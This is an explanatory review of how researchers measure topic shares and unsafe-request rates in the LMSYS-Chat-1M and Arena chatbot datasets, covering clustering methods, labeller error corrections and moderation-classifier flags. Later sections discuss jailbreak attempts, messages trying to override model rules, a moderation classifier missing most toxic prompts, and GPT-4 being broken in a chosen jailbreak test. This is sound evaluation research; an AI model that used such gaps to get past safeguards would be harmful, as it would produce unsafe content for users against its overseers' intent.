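# What people ask chatbots: topic shares and unsafe-request rates in the LMSYS and Arena data

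## Where the conversations come from and what is counted

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a public dataset of one million conversations between people and 25 large language models, the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. LMSYS, a university research group, collected the conversations on a free website between April and August 2023 and released them the same year. Other researchers have since used them to study what people ask chatbots and how often they ask for something unsafe. The results are usually percentages, which depend on who visited the website, what the researchers counted, and how well the software sorted it.

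Public data on chatbot conversations was rare in 2023 because the companies with the most popular chatbots kept their logs private, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, attributed largely to competition. They added that it was hard for anyone else to collect such data, because hosting language models is expensive and few people want to chat with a free model when a better commercial one exists. A year later, *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for browsing chat logs, still described such logs as largely opaque to open research, and named LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat as recent exceptions. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, used a similar exchange to collect their data, offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats, and also gathered a million conversations.

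### A website for ranking models

LMSYS made its own chatbot, Vicuna, by further training Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that users had shared. In late April 2023 the group opened Chatbot Arena (the Arena), where the public could compare Vicuna with its rivals. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) described how the site worked in *Chatbot Arena*, a week after the launch. In each battle, a visitor typed a prompt, meaning a message to a model, and two models with hidden names answered side by side. The visitor could vote for the better answer or keep chatting first, and the names appeared after the vote. LMSYS used the votes to rank the models. The site logged all other interactions too, but at first the group published only the votes because it worried about privacy and toxic content in the text.

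The million conversations are a by-product of a contest between models. LMSYS used the contest's regularly updated rankings as an incentive for people to visit.

Visitors in 2023 could chat with a single model, with two anonymous models in a battle, or with two models of their own choosing. LMSYS-Chat-1M mixes conversations from all three modes and has no field showing which one was used. Visitors didn't have to register or pay, and LMSYS didn't pay them, but they had to accept terms of use that gave the group permission to publish what they wrote. The site offered no ready-made prompts. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) defend this choice in *Chatbot Arena*, a later paper about the site, as a way to get more varied prompts.

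Before releasing the dataset, LMSYS tried to remove conversations that contained personal information. It also attached to each message the output of OpenAI's moderation service, an automatic classifier that marks text as sexual, violent, hateful, harassing or related to self-harm. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept unsafe and repeated conversations so that the data would stay close to real use. They concede that a site without registration or filtering collects a lot of junk and duplicates. If someone sends the same template five hundred times, the dataset can include all five hundred conversations.

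The million conversations were selected from a larger log and come from 210,479 users, an average of just under five conversations each. Users are counted by distinct IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The language detector found 154 languages, of which English is the most common and Portuguese the second most common. Conversations average 2.0 turns, each made up of one user prompt and the model's reply. Prompts average 69.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) and replies 214.5.

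Vicuna-13B accounts for 490,712 conversations, about 49% of the total, because it was the site's default model. Alpaca-13B, a Stanford model, accounts for 62,469. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, from the model families behind ChatGPT at the time, together account for 14,882, or 1.5%.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts remain useful whichever model answered, since anyone can run them through a different one. This seems right for first prompts, at least once the visitor has decided to use the site. But users write follow-up prompts in response to the model's last answer, and a weak answer may prompt a correction or second try that a better model would have made unnecessary. The mix of models matters most for safety figures that count the model's replies along with the user's messages, because Vicuna and Alpaca had no safety training, and open models of that sort produced unsafe text more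 often than the commercial ones did.

### Later releases and new names

The site has changed its name twice. It moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 because, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project was mature enough to stand alone. On 27 May 2025 it relaunched as LMArena, by then a company with $100 million in seed funding. On 28 January 2026 it renamed itself Arena and reported 60 million conversations a month, which is about a million every half day.

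Three other public releases are useful for comparison with LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* came out in July 2023. In February 2025, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Arena Explorer* released a second set of battles and a method for sorting prompts into topics. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* followed in July 2025.

| Release | Period of collection | Size | What one row holds |
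|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | April–June 2023 | 33,000 | a battle and its vote |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2023 | April–August 2023 | 1,000,000 | a conversation with one model |
| February 2025 | June–August 2024 | about 100,000 | a battle and its vote |
| July 2025 | April–July 2025 | about 140,000 | one vote, with the conversation that led to it |

Unlike LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other datasets contain only battles that ended in a vote. A difference between topic shares from 2023 and 2025 may reflect a change in what people ask, or only the difference between casual chats with a default model and prompts that people wrote to test two models against each other.

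All of these are small samples of the traffic. LMSYS (2024) promised to share 20% of its vote data periodically and withhold the rest, so that developers could not fit their models to the test. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)*, a post from April 2025, reported that 1.5 million prompts had been released by then. The collection has grown much faster than the releases, reaching more than 700 million conversations by June 2026, by Arena's count. The only dataset announced by name in Arena's list of research posts from November 2025 to November 2026 is a history of the leaderboards, which records rankings but not what people asked.

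### Users, conversations, prompts and votes

"Thirty per cent of chatbot use is coding" can mean at least four things, because use can be counted in users, conversations, prompts or votes. Suppose ten people visit a chatbot site. Nine hold one conversation each, with two prompts, and two of those nine ask about code. The tenth is a programmer who holds eleven conversations, all about code, with four prompts in each. Coding's share is then 30% by users (3 of 10), 65% by conversations (13 of 20) and 77% by prompts (48 of 62). Now suppose the programmer always chats with a single model and never votes. Five of the others vote once each, one of them after a question about code, so coding's share by votes is 20%.

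All four numbers are correct. The share of users measures how common an activity is among people, and the share of prompts is closer to a measure of how much work the models do on it. Writers go wrong when they report a figure in the wrong unit or compare figures in different units. This mistake is easy to make with Zheng and colleagues' results, because their topic analysis sorts prompts while their best-known safety figure, about 5%, is a share of conversations. A long conversation has more chances than a short one to contain an unsafe message.

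The heavy user in the example has real counterparts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, used a later and larger edition of WildChat. To exclude addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, the researchers removed any that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and any with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, and 677,000 conversations, about 21% of the total. The removed addresses averaged roughly 218 conversations each, compared with 1.4 for the rest.

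An IP address does not reliably identify one person. A whole office may share one, and somebody who switches from home internet to mobile data will usually be counted as two people. The 210,479 "users" in LMSYS-Chat-1M are IP addresses, so the actual number of people could be higher or lower.

Outside researchers cannot apply the same filter to LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its public files have no user identifiers or timestamps, according to *RAW* (2026), a paper on how chatbot users react to refusals. Researchers using those files therefore cannot tell whether a thousand similar prompts came from a thousand people or from one, or compute the share of users who asked about a given topic. The smaller July 2023 release includes an anonymised user ID and a timestamp, but covers only about 13,000 users and only battles with votes.

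Votes are the narrowest of the four units. Chiang and colleagues report that by January 2024 the Arena had 243,329 conversations with votes from 90,051 users, averaging 1.3 turns each. They estimated more than a million user visits by March, but note that a visit need not lead to a vote because the site also offers direct chat. In June 2025 LMArena still offered direct chat, as well as comparisons between two models the user picked, alongside the battles. By June 2026 the company's totals worked out to between eight and nine conversations per vote.

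Since the 2025 relaunch, users can also keep chatting after a vote, with two newly drawn models, and vote again. One session can therefore produce many rows in the July 2025 release. LMArena found that about 70% of votes were the first of their session and that the longest session had 118 votes. For its statistics on the new site, it counts only the first vote in each session, so that long sessions do not weigh more than short ones.

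### Correcting for a labeller's mistakes

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so a program labels which prompts are about coding or which messages are unsafe. It labels some items incorrectly and misses others that it should have labeled. Precision is the fraction of labeled items that are labeled correctly, and recall is the fraction of items that should be labeled that the program finds.

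Take 1,000 prompts, of which 100 really are about coding. A labeller tags 80 prompts as coding, and 60 of those tags are right. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The measured share of coding is 8%, while the true share is 10%. Anyone who knows the precision and the recall can get from one to the other:

true share = measured share × precision ÷ recall

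Multiplying 8% by 0.75 leaves the 6% of prompts that the labeller tagged correctly. Those are only 60% of all the coding prompts, so dividing by 0.60 gives the true share, 10%. A labeller that gets many individual prompts wrong can still produce an accurate share if its precision and recall are equal, because the number of false tags then equals the number of missed prompts.

The correction can be large in practice. LMArena uses a language model to tag prompts that test instruction following, and in 2025 it replaced the old tagging model with a new one. On a small test set, the old model had a precision of 0.566 and a recall of 0.886, while the new one had a precision of 0.886 and a recall of 0.698. By the formula, the old model would tag about 157 prompts for every 100 that should have been tagged, and the new one about 79. The measured share would fall by about half even if people's requests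 didn't change, and LMArena attributes most of the drop in that category to the switch. The reference labels came from a vote among four other language models, with two votes enough for a label, so these precision and recall figures measure agreement with other models, not with human readers.

Precision measured on one collection can't reliably be used to correct figures from another, because it depends on how common the label is. In the coding example, the labeller wrongly tagged 20 of the 900 other prompts, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. On a site where only 20 prompts in 1,000 are about coding, the same labeller would still catch 60% of them, or 12, but at the same false-alarm rate it would also tag about 22 of the other 980. The measured share would be 3.4% when the true share is 2%, and precision would drop from 75% to about 35%. A researcher who corrected the new figure with the old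 precision would get a little over 4%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected number. Precision has to come from a check on the same data, or at least on data where the label is about as common. This matters most for rare labels, where a few false alarms per hundred other prompts can outnumber all the real cases.

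## How prompts are sorted into topics, and the shares that result

Zheng and colleagues used a program to group similar prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, then asked GPT-4 to name each group, rather than starting from a list of topics. Later studies of Arena prompts also grouped the prompts before naming the groups, but with different software and settings. In 2025 LMArena also published shares for a fixed set of categories.

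### Twenty clusters from 2023

Zheng and colleagues drew 100,000 English conversations at random and extracted all the user prompts, including follow-ups. They discarded prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536. The lower limit removes greetings and messages such as "continue", but also some real requests, such as "Write a python quicksort" (24 characters). The upper limit removes prompts containing a long pasted program or document.

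Zheng and colleagues then turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from the text. They used a free model called all-mpnet-base-v2. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so if the numbers are treated as coordinates, questions about Python errors lie close together and far from a request for a love poem.

To group the embeddings they used k-means, an algorithm that needs to know in advance how many clusters to make. They chose 20. The algorithm places 20 centres among the points and assigns each prompt to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its prompts, reassigns the prompts, and repeats until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

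sum over all prompts of (distance from the prompt to the centre of its cluster)²

The method assigns every prompt to a cluster, even if the fit is poor. The researchers chose the number of clusters. Coding takes up five of the 20, but some of those five would probably have merged if the limit had been ten, and they would have split further if it had been a hundred.

GPT-4 named each cluster from the 100 prompts closest to its centre. At the dataset's average of two prompts per conversation, the sample held about 200,000 prompts before the length limits, or up to 10,000 per cluster on average. Each name is therefore based on roughly 1% of an average cluster, and can be wrong for many prompts near the cluster's edge.

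According to *Sexual queries on AI chatbots make up 10% of total questions*, a news item about the paper, the leading clusters concerned software errors and their solutions, followed by AI tools, software design and programming. Geography and travel, text summaries, and business strategy came next. Hi-Network's *Nearly 10% of people ask AI chatbots for explicit content* (2023) reported that role-play and three clusters of sexual or toxic content ranked lower.

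### Do most of the questions concern coding?

Zheng and colleagues write that the majority of questions relate to coding and software, citing clusters 1, 2, 6, 16 and 18. If "majority" means more than half, this is probably wrong. Sumability's *Study Finds 10% of Real-World Chatbot Conversations Focus on Erotic Topics* lists the three unsafe clusters, 9, 15 and 17, with shares of 5.71%, 3.91% and 2.66%. These shares fall as the cluster numbers rise, which suggests that the clusters are numbered by size.

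In that case, clusters 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 each hold at least 5.71% of the prompts, and clusters 10 to 14 each hold at least 3.91%. These ten clusters and the three unsafe ones together hold at least 60%, which leaves at most 40% for coding.

This estimate relies on second-hand figures and a guess about the numbering. But Hi-Network also describes the top half of the interactions as a mixture of programming, travel tips and writing help, which is hard to reconcile with a coding majority. Zheng and colleagues may have meant that coding was the largest theme, even if it made up less than half of the interactions, since they compare their result with a survey of ChatGPT users in which programming was the most common use.

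Clusters 14 and 20 contain many prompts built from the same template. Zheng and colleagues noticed this when they inspected the clusters by hand, and suspect that someone generated the prompts with a script and submitted them in batches. If the clusters are numbered by size, cluster 14 holds between 3.91% and 5.71% of all prompts, so a few scripts may account for as large a share as a topic that thousands of people asked about. Deleting both clusters would raise the other shares slightly, though coding still could not exceed about 41%. The scripts also affect how the remaining prompts are divided, because templates largely fill two of the 20 k-means clusters.

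The caption of the figure showing these shares includes a warning that they might not reflect real-world topics, and that "more rigorous calibration and de-duplication" is left to future work. The first versions of the paper, from September 2023, did not have this warning, but it had been added by March 2024.

### Clusters without a fixed number

For their 2024 paper on the Arena, Chiang and colleagues repeated the exercise with BERTopic, a toolkit that lets the number of clusters vary. They turned each prompt into 1,536 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model, then reduced these to five with UMAP, a program designed to keep neighbouring prompts together.

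The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then identified dense groups of prompts. It measures how far each prompt is from its nearest neighbours, links prompts where those distances are small, and keeps the groups that hold together over a wide range of density thresholds. Prompts in sparse areas may be left unclustered. Chiang and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at 32 prompts and had GPT-4-Turbo name each cluster from ten sampled prompts.

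Chiang and colleagues found 600 clusters. The largest, on wordplay and phonetics, held 1.0% of the prompts, and the 16 largest together held only about 10%. Two of those 16 were about coding, with web development at 0.7% and database queries at 0.5%. Coding had led the list in 2023, but this finer method split coding prompts among many small clusters, such as one on Python game programming (0.2%) and another on running several processes at once in C and C++ (0.3%). The paper does not give a combined share for coding.

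The paper presents the many small clusters as a sign of diverse prompts. This is partly true, but the minimum cluster size of 32 is very small for a collection of this size, and a higher minimum would have produced fewer, larger clusters. The results also seem to vary between runs. A second list in the paper, which compares two models by topic, includes a poetry cluster with 1.1% of the prompts, more than the cluster reported as the largest. The two lists therefore probably come from different runs.

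Prompts that fit no cluster can change the shares even more. *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers prompts to AI coding assistants and not Arena prompts, found 20 clusters with the same family of algorithm, but 52.4% of the prompts belonged to none of them. The largest cluster had 4,182 prompts, which is 6.7% of all prompts or 14% of those in clusters. A reader who doesn't know which base the researchers used could be wrong by a factor of two.

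The method sometimes fails to find usable topics. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a study of a site where people compare code written by different models, tried Chiang and colleagues' procedure on its own prompts and found no clear boundaries between topics. Four of the authors then read a random half of the prompts and settled on six topics by hand, including web design, game development and problem solving.

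### Arena Explorer and the choice of embedding model

Tang and colleagues also used BERTopic for Arena Explorer, which they published in February 2025. They took battles from June to August 2024, kept the English prompts and removed duplicates, which left about 52,000. They required at least 20 prompts per cluster and had GPT-4o name each cluster from 20 typical examples. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN left some prompts unassigned. Tang and colleagues placed these in the clusters that seemed closest, so every prompt counts towards a topic.

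The clusters were often very narrow. One of the largest in creative writing consisted of parodies of the video game Genshin Impact. A topic that specific may come from a few users who kept sending variations of the same prompt, and removing exact duplicates would not filter those out.

Tang and colleagues then ran the procedure again on the names and descriptions of the narrow clusters to group them into broad categories. The three largest were Tech Programming, Creative Writing, and Puzzles & Math. Because this step assigns all the prompts in a narrow cluster together, one decision about where a cluster belongs can move hundreds of prompts from one broad category to another.

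They tested how much the embedding model mattered by running the same 10,000 prompts through two models. With all-mpnet-base-v2, which Zheng and colleagues had used in 2023, clusters about AI merged into a large Tech Programming category. With OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-large, AI became its own category and the broad categories were closer in size.

Neither result is a mistake, because whether a question about how chatbots work counts as programming is a matter of definition. Tang and colleagues say that the choice "depends on human preference". The 2023 figures have the same ambiguity. One of the five coding clusters covers AI tools as well as software design and programming, so some of what Zheng and colleagues count as coding may be conversation about AI.

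Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, rejected the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 because it produced topics with little coherence. They also tried k-means and found that it forced prompts into clusters where they didn't belong. They then used a smaller embedding model with HDBSCAN, adjusted the settings until the topics looked coherent to them, and settled on 29 topics.

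The paper that reports 29 topics gives LMSYS-Chat-1M as its source, almost certainly in error. Its data include votes between two models' answers, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has no votes. Two of the most frequent models in its data, gpt-4-1106-preview and claude-2.1, came out in November 2023, three months after collection for LMSYS-Chat-1M ended. The data probably came from a later release of Arena battles, so the 29 topics should not be cited as a finding about the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

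Their shares also need care because they left out about 24,000 prompts that HDBSCAN could not place. The ten largest topics cover more than 78% of the material they did classify. They also grouped whole conversations, including the models' replies, whereas the other studies grouped only what users wrote. If a model answers a vague question with code, the conversation may be grouped under a programming topic.

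None of the descriptions of these Arena analyses includes a test on prompts whose topics were already known. *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use* reports such a test of Anthropic's own system for summarising chatbot use, which recovered the known mix of topics in a set of artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. Artificial conversations are likely to be tidier than real ones, so this is a fairly easy test, but a similar test of the Arena analyses would at least show how far off a share can be.

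### The categories of July 2025

In July 2025, LMArena instead reported how many prompts fell into each of seven fixed categories. A prompt can belong to several categories. For example, a prompt that includes a long program and asks for a difficult change under strict conditions may count as a coding prompt, a long query, a hard prompt and an instruction-following prompt. The shares therefore add up to about 134%.

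The table shows the published shares, which cover only the first vote of each session on the new interface. For the four categories with published precision and recall, it also shows the true share, calculated with the correction formula, and the share the old labelling model would have produced for the same prompts.

| Category | Published share | Corrected share | Expected with the old labeller |
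|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.33% | 49% | 31% |
| Coding | 25.78% | – | – |
| Instruction following | 21.01% | 27% | 42% |
| Multi-turn | 17.76% | – | – |
| Long queries | 13.46% | – | – |
| Creative writing | 11.65% | 12% | 12% |
| Maths | 6.94% | 6% | 7% |

For instruction following, the corrected share is 21.01% × 0.886 ÷ 0.698, or about 27%. Running the formula backwards with the old labeller's precision and recall gives 27% × 0.886 ÷ 0.566, or about 42%.

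This assumes that the small test set resembles the site's traffic, and LMArena's accuracy figures suggest that the two differ. The new labeller classified 92.9% of the test prompts correctly. Given its precision and recall, that means about 18% of the test prompts were instruction-following ones, well below the 27% that the formula gives for the site. Precision tends to be higher where a category is more common.

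It is safer here to carry over the false-alarm rates, which are about 2% for the new labeller and 15% for the old. The true share is then 28%, and the old labeller would have given 36%. The drop is smaller than the formula suggests but still large, and LMArena is right to attribute most of it to the labeller.

By the same calculation, the switch to the new labeller would by itself raise the share of hard prompts from about 31% to 37%, because the new labeller finds more of them than the old one did. LMArena reports a substantial increase in this category and does not connect it with the new labeller, but the switch may explain at least part of it. The reported decline in creative writing is more likely to be real, because the two labellers should give almost the same share.

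A separate field in the released data records whether a conversation involves code. LMArena gives no precision or recall for this field, so nobody can use them to correct the 25.78% coding share. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap with ChatGPT, where programming makes up 4.2% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

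### Coding's share over time

| Analysis | Period of the prompts | Method | Result for coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | April–August 2023 | 20 clusters, with every prompt in one | five clusters, described as the majority |
| Chiang and colleagues | April 2023–January 2024 | 600 clusters | many small clusters, no total |
| Tang and colleagues | June–August 2024 | narrow clusters combined into broad ones | one of the three largest categories |
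| LMArena | up to July 2025 | overlapping labels | 25.78% |

LMArena compared votes from before and after 17 April 2025 and found a substantial increase in coding. Comparing the "majority" of 2023 with the 25.78% of 2025 would instead imply that coding's share had roughly halved, and starting from the estimated ceiling of 40% would still allow a steep fall. LMArena's comparison is better evidence because it uses the same category on the same site, although the interface changed during the later period, which may have brought in different visitors.

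The 2023 and 2025 shares can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. Zheng and colleagues counted English prompts of moderate length, many of them from casual chats with a single model, and put each prompt in one cluster. LMArena counted votes in more than 100 languages, and a prompt could belong to coding and several other categories at once. The shares would differ even if every prompt were labelled perfectly.

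A researcher could get closer to measuring a trend by running one labeller over the battles that LMSYS and LMArena released in July 2023, February 2025 and July 2025, and checking its precision and recall on each release. LMSYS-Chat-1M, though large, would fit poorly into the series because it mixes battles with casual chats.

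## How unsafe requests are flagged, and what the 5% rate means

The 5% unsafe rate for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from OpenAI's moderation classifier, not from the topic clusters. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if the classifier flagged any message in it, including the model's replies. They found 54,427 unsafe conversations, or 5.4% of the million, which they round to 5%.

The rate counts unsafe requests whether or not the model refused them. It also counts innocent prompts that got an explicit reply, so it covers more than what users asked for.

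| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of flagged conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% | 3.40% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% | 2.12% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% | 0.95% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% | 0.09% |

The category counts add up to 69,088, which is more than the number of flagged conversations, because a conversation can fall into more than one category. Only 20,459 conversations, 2.0% of the dataset, were flagged but not for sexual content.

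The 5% rate measures how often text is flagged under five categories, not how often people ask for dangerous help. Zheng and colleagues describe sexual content as text meant to arouse, and their violence category includes any depiction of death or injury, which a crime story may well contain. Hi-Network says some of the paper's unsafe examples resemble the erotic fiction sold in bookshops. None of the five categories covers fraud or hacking, so a calmly worded request for help with either could go unflagged.

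### The "10%" headlines

News coverage in 2023 often gave a figure of 10% instead, which comes from the clusters. Three clusters are unsafe. Requests for explicit stories make up 5.71% of the sampled English prompts and sexual role-play 3.91%, or 9.6% together. The third cluster, on toxic behaviour across different identities, makes up another 2.66%. Sumability, the source of these shares, counts all three as erotic, but their total is 12.3%, which is higher than the 10% in the news coverage.

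The headlines also differ on what the 10% is a share of. Hi-Network's describes it as a share of people, and Sumability's as a share of conversations. Only *Sexual queries on AI chatbots make up 10% of total questions* uses the right unit, since Zheng and colleagues clustered prompts. The share of people could be much lower than 10% if a few users role-played at length, or higher if many visitors tried one explicit prompt among many ordinary ones.

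Hi-Network adds to the confusion by saying that automatic tagging labeled the three clusters "unsafe". The moderation classifier was not used to form or name the clusters.

The clusters suggest much more sexual content than the flags do, even when the flags are counted per message. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) counted the flags on individual messages in the dataset's 777,453 English conversations. The classifier had flagged 2.58% of user messages as sexual, while the two erotic clusters contained 9.6% of English prompts.

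Zheng and colleagues clustered only prompts of moderate length, which may explain some of the gap. The length limits could explain all of it only if they removed nearly three quarters of the prompts and none of the sexual ones. More likely, the clusters include some prompts that are not explicit, such as ordinary love stories, and the classifier misses some explicit ones. If every prompt in the two clusters were explicit, the classifier would have flagged at most about a quarter of them.

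### How much the classifier misses

Zheng and colleagues found many harmful messages that the classifier had not flagged, including plain requests for erotic stories, and expect the dataset to contain more unsafe content than the 5% flagged. They tested several models on 110 messages they had labelled by hand. Most were toxic messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's classifier had missed, and 25 were harmless. The classifier's newer version, released in August 2023, had a micro-F1 score of 0.36, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4.

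F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × correct labels ÷ (2 × correct labels + wrong labels + missed labels)

"Micro" means that the score is calculated from the labels in all the categories together, so categories with more messages have more influence on it. Suppose there are 100 correct labels. A classifier that assigns 22 of them and no wrong ones has a recall of 22% and scores 44 ÷ 122, or 0.36. One that assigns 36 of them and 64 wrong ones has a recall of 36% but also scores 0.36.

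Neither number would be the classifier's recall on the whole dataset, because the researchers built the test from an earlier version's failures. Suppose a collection has 1,000 unsafe messages, and the new version catches everything the old one did plus 22% of what the old one missed. If the old version caught 900, the new one catches 922, a recall of 92%. If the old version caught 100, the new one catches 298, a recall of 30%. In both cases, the new version would score 22% on a test made of the messages the old one missed.

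A random sample gives a better idea of overall recall. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled opening prompts from LMSYS's public Vicuna demo, which also supplied part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The prompts date from 30 March to 12 April 2023, shortly before the Arena opened, and more than 99% are in English.

Four researchers first labelled 720 prompts and found that 7.22% were toxic, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. To save work on the rest, they used Perspective API, another automatic toxicity detector, to set aside prompts that were very unlikely to be toxic, then read the remaining prompts themselves. In the trial, this filter had missed only one of 48 toxic prompts. The full set of 10,166 prompts has a toxicity rate of 7.10%, or 7.18% in the version that Lin and colleagues describe in a blog post about the release.

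On these prompts, OpenAI's classifier had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%, so it missed almost nine in ten of the toxic ones. At those rates, it would flag about 1% of the prompts as toxic, while human readers found 7.1% to be toxic. Lin and colleagues also trained a small language model on half of their data. On the other half, it had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 68.7%, so it would flag about 6.4% of prompts.

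Using the same precision and recall to correct the flag rates in LMSYS-Chat-1M gives a result that is not believable. Zeng and colleagues report that the classifier flagged 4.03% of opening messages in English. Multiplying that by the precision (0.843) and dividing by the recall (0.117) gives 29%, four times the rate that human readers found on the demo.

The traffic may have become more explicit after early April, or OpenAI may have made its classifier more sensitive, or both. Lin and colleagues also took their definition of toxicity from earlier research rather than from OpenAI's categories. The true unsafe rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M is probably above 5%, but measuring how far above would require hand-labelling a random sample of that dataset.

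### What users wrote

Zeng and colleagues get closer to a rate of unsafe requests by counting only users' messages. The classifier flagged 3.65% of the about 1.5 million user messages in the English conversations. It flagged 2.58% of them as sexual and 1.10% as harassment or hate.

Opening messages were flagged more often than later ones (4.03% against 3.25%). About 31,000 English conversations, or 57% of all flagged conversations in the dataset, counted as unsafe before any model had answered. Many people evidently arrived with an explicit or provocative prompt ready. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the setting, where visitors come to probe and compare models.

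They also wanted to know how often users mistreat the model. The moderation classifier can't measure this because it flags both insults aimed at the chatbot and requests for racist jokes, without distinguishing between them. So they wrote a second detector, a list of search patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats, aggressive demands and attempts to override the model's rules. It flagged 2.12% of user messages.

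The two detectors rarely flag the same messages. Only about a tenth of the messages that matched a pattern also had a moderation flag for harassment or hate. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages, counting moderation flags of every kind. The 5% that Zheng and colleagues report is a separate figure, based on a different unit and different detectors.

To estimate mistreatment, Zeng and colleagues left out moderation flags for sexual content, violence and self-harm. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max, judge samples of the remaining flagged messages, then multiplied the number of messages in each group by the share it judged to be real cases. The table shows this calculation, reconstructed from their counts.

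| Which detector flagged the message | User messages | Share judged real | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Moderation (harassment or hate) only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |

The total is about 13,500 messages, or 0.90% of all user messages. Many of the messages the classifier flags as harassment or hate are requests for toxic text about other people, and most are not aimed at the chatbot. The requests often use a template that names a different social group each time, and they may also make up much of the cluster on toxic behaviour across identities.

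The 0.90% figure is adjusted for false alarms but not for missed cases. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment, or 14%. The sample is tiny and comes from one part of the dataset, but even the low end of its margin of error, 5.5%, is several times 0.90%. So 0.90% is best read as the share of messages that the detectors flagged correctly, and the total could be much larger, at least under the study's broad definition of mistreatment, which includes pressing the model for explicit role-play.

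Repetition inflates the counts as well. Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of flagged messages, apparently those matching the search patterns, were exact copies of an earlier one. The 6,403 messages flagged as attempts to override the model's rules contained only 2,199 different texts. Without user identifiers, researchers can't tell whether one person sent the same text many times or many people copied it from the same web page.

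### Why the rate depends on the models

The flag rate varies widely between models. The percentages below come from Zheng and colleagues' published counts for seven of the 25 models.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
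| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Zheng and colleagues call a conversation with a flagged user message a "jailbreak attempt", meaning an effort to get around a model's safeguards. The term doesn't fit conversations with Vicuna and Alpaca, which had no safety training to get around. Many of the flagged conversations may simply contain requests for erotica.

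The effect of safety training is clearer in the models' replies. Users sent flagged messages to Llama-2-13B-chat nearly as often as to Vicuna-13B, but Llama's replies drew flags in only 53 of almost 30,000 conversations. Hi-Network's report that GPT-4 "gets broken a third of the time" refers to a separate test on 50 jailbreak conversations that the researchers picked. In the logged conversations, GPT-4's replies drew a flag 1.5% of the time.

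Vicuna-33B's conversations were flagged unusually often, even though it belongs to the same family as Vicuna-13B. It accounts for 3.1% of the dataset's conversations but at least 13% of the flagged ones, and most of its flagged replies were sexual. Without it, the overall flagged rate would fall from 5.4% to 4.9% or less.

Zeng and colleagues looked for the cause of such differences, but only for harassment and hate. Among the 24 models with enough English conversations, the share of conversations with a user message flagged for either category ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. The researchers then compared opening messages, which users write before seeing a reply, with later ones. Flag rates varied more across models for opening messages (0.20% to 7.03%) than for later ones (0.34% to 2.26%). Removing repeated opening prompts narrowed the range for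 opening messages, but it was still much wider than the range for later ones.

They conclude that the differences come mostly from whom each model attracts, not from how it behaves in the conversation. This is convincing but incomplete, because a model's past behaviour can influence who chooses it. A visitor who has learned that one model will write anything may choose it next time. Outside battles, visitors can also adapt their opening prompt to the model they have chosen.

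A model's replies may also affect what users write next. The classifier flagged 1.73% of user messages for harassment or hate when the model had just apologised, compared with 0.64% otherwise. Part of this gap arises because already hostile users tend to stay hostile, and the gap shrinks when Zeng and colleagues account for the previous message. They found a similar pattern after refusals. If a user repeats an explicit request after a refusal, the share of flagged messages can rise while the share of flagged conversations stays the same.

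Selection may also explain the result for Vicuna-33B, although no one has tested this for sexual content. Casual visitors got Vicuna-13B by default, but users had to select Vicuna-33B to chat with it alone.

The mix of models can therefore change a site's unsafe rate even if the rate for each model stays the same. If 90% of conversations are with Vicuna-13B and 10% with Vicuna-33B, users send a flagged message in 5.2% of conversations (0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 22.8%). With an even split, the figure is 13%. This assumes that each model keeps the same kind of users. If LMSYS had made Vicuna-33B the default, casual visitors would have used it instead, and its rate would probably have fallen.

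## Who uses the site, and what other usage studies find

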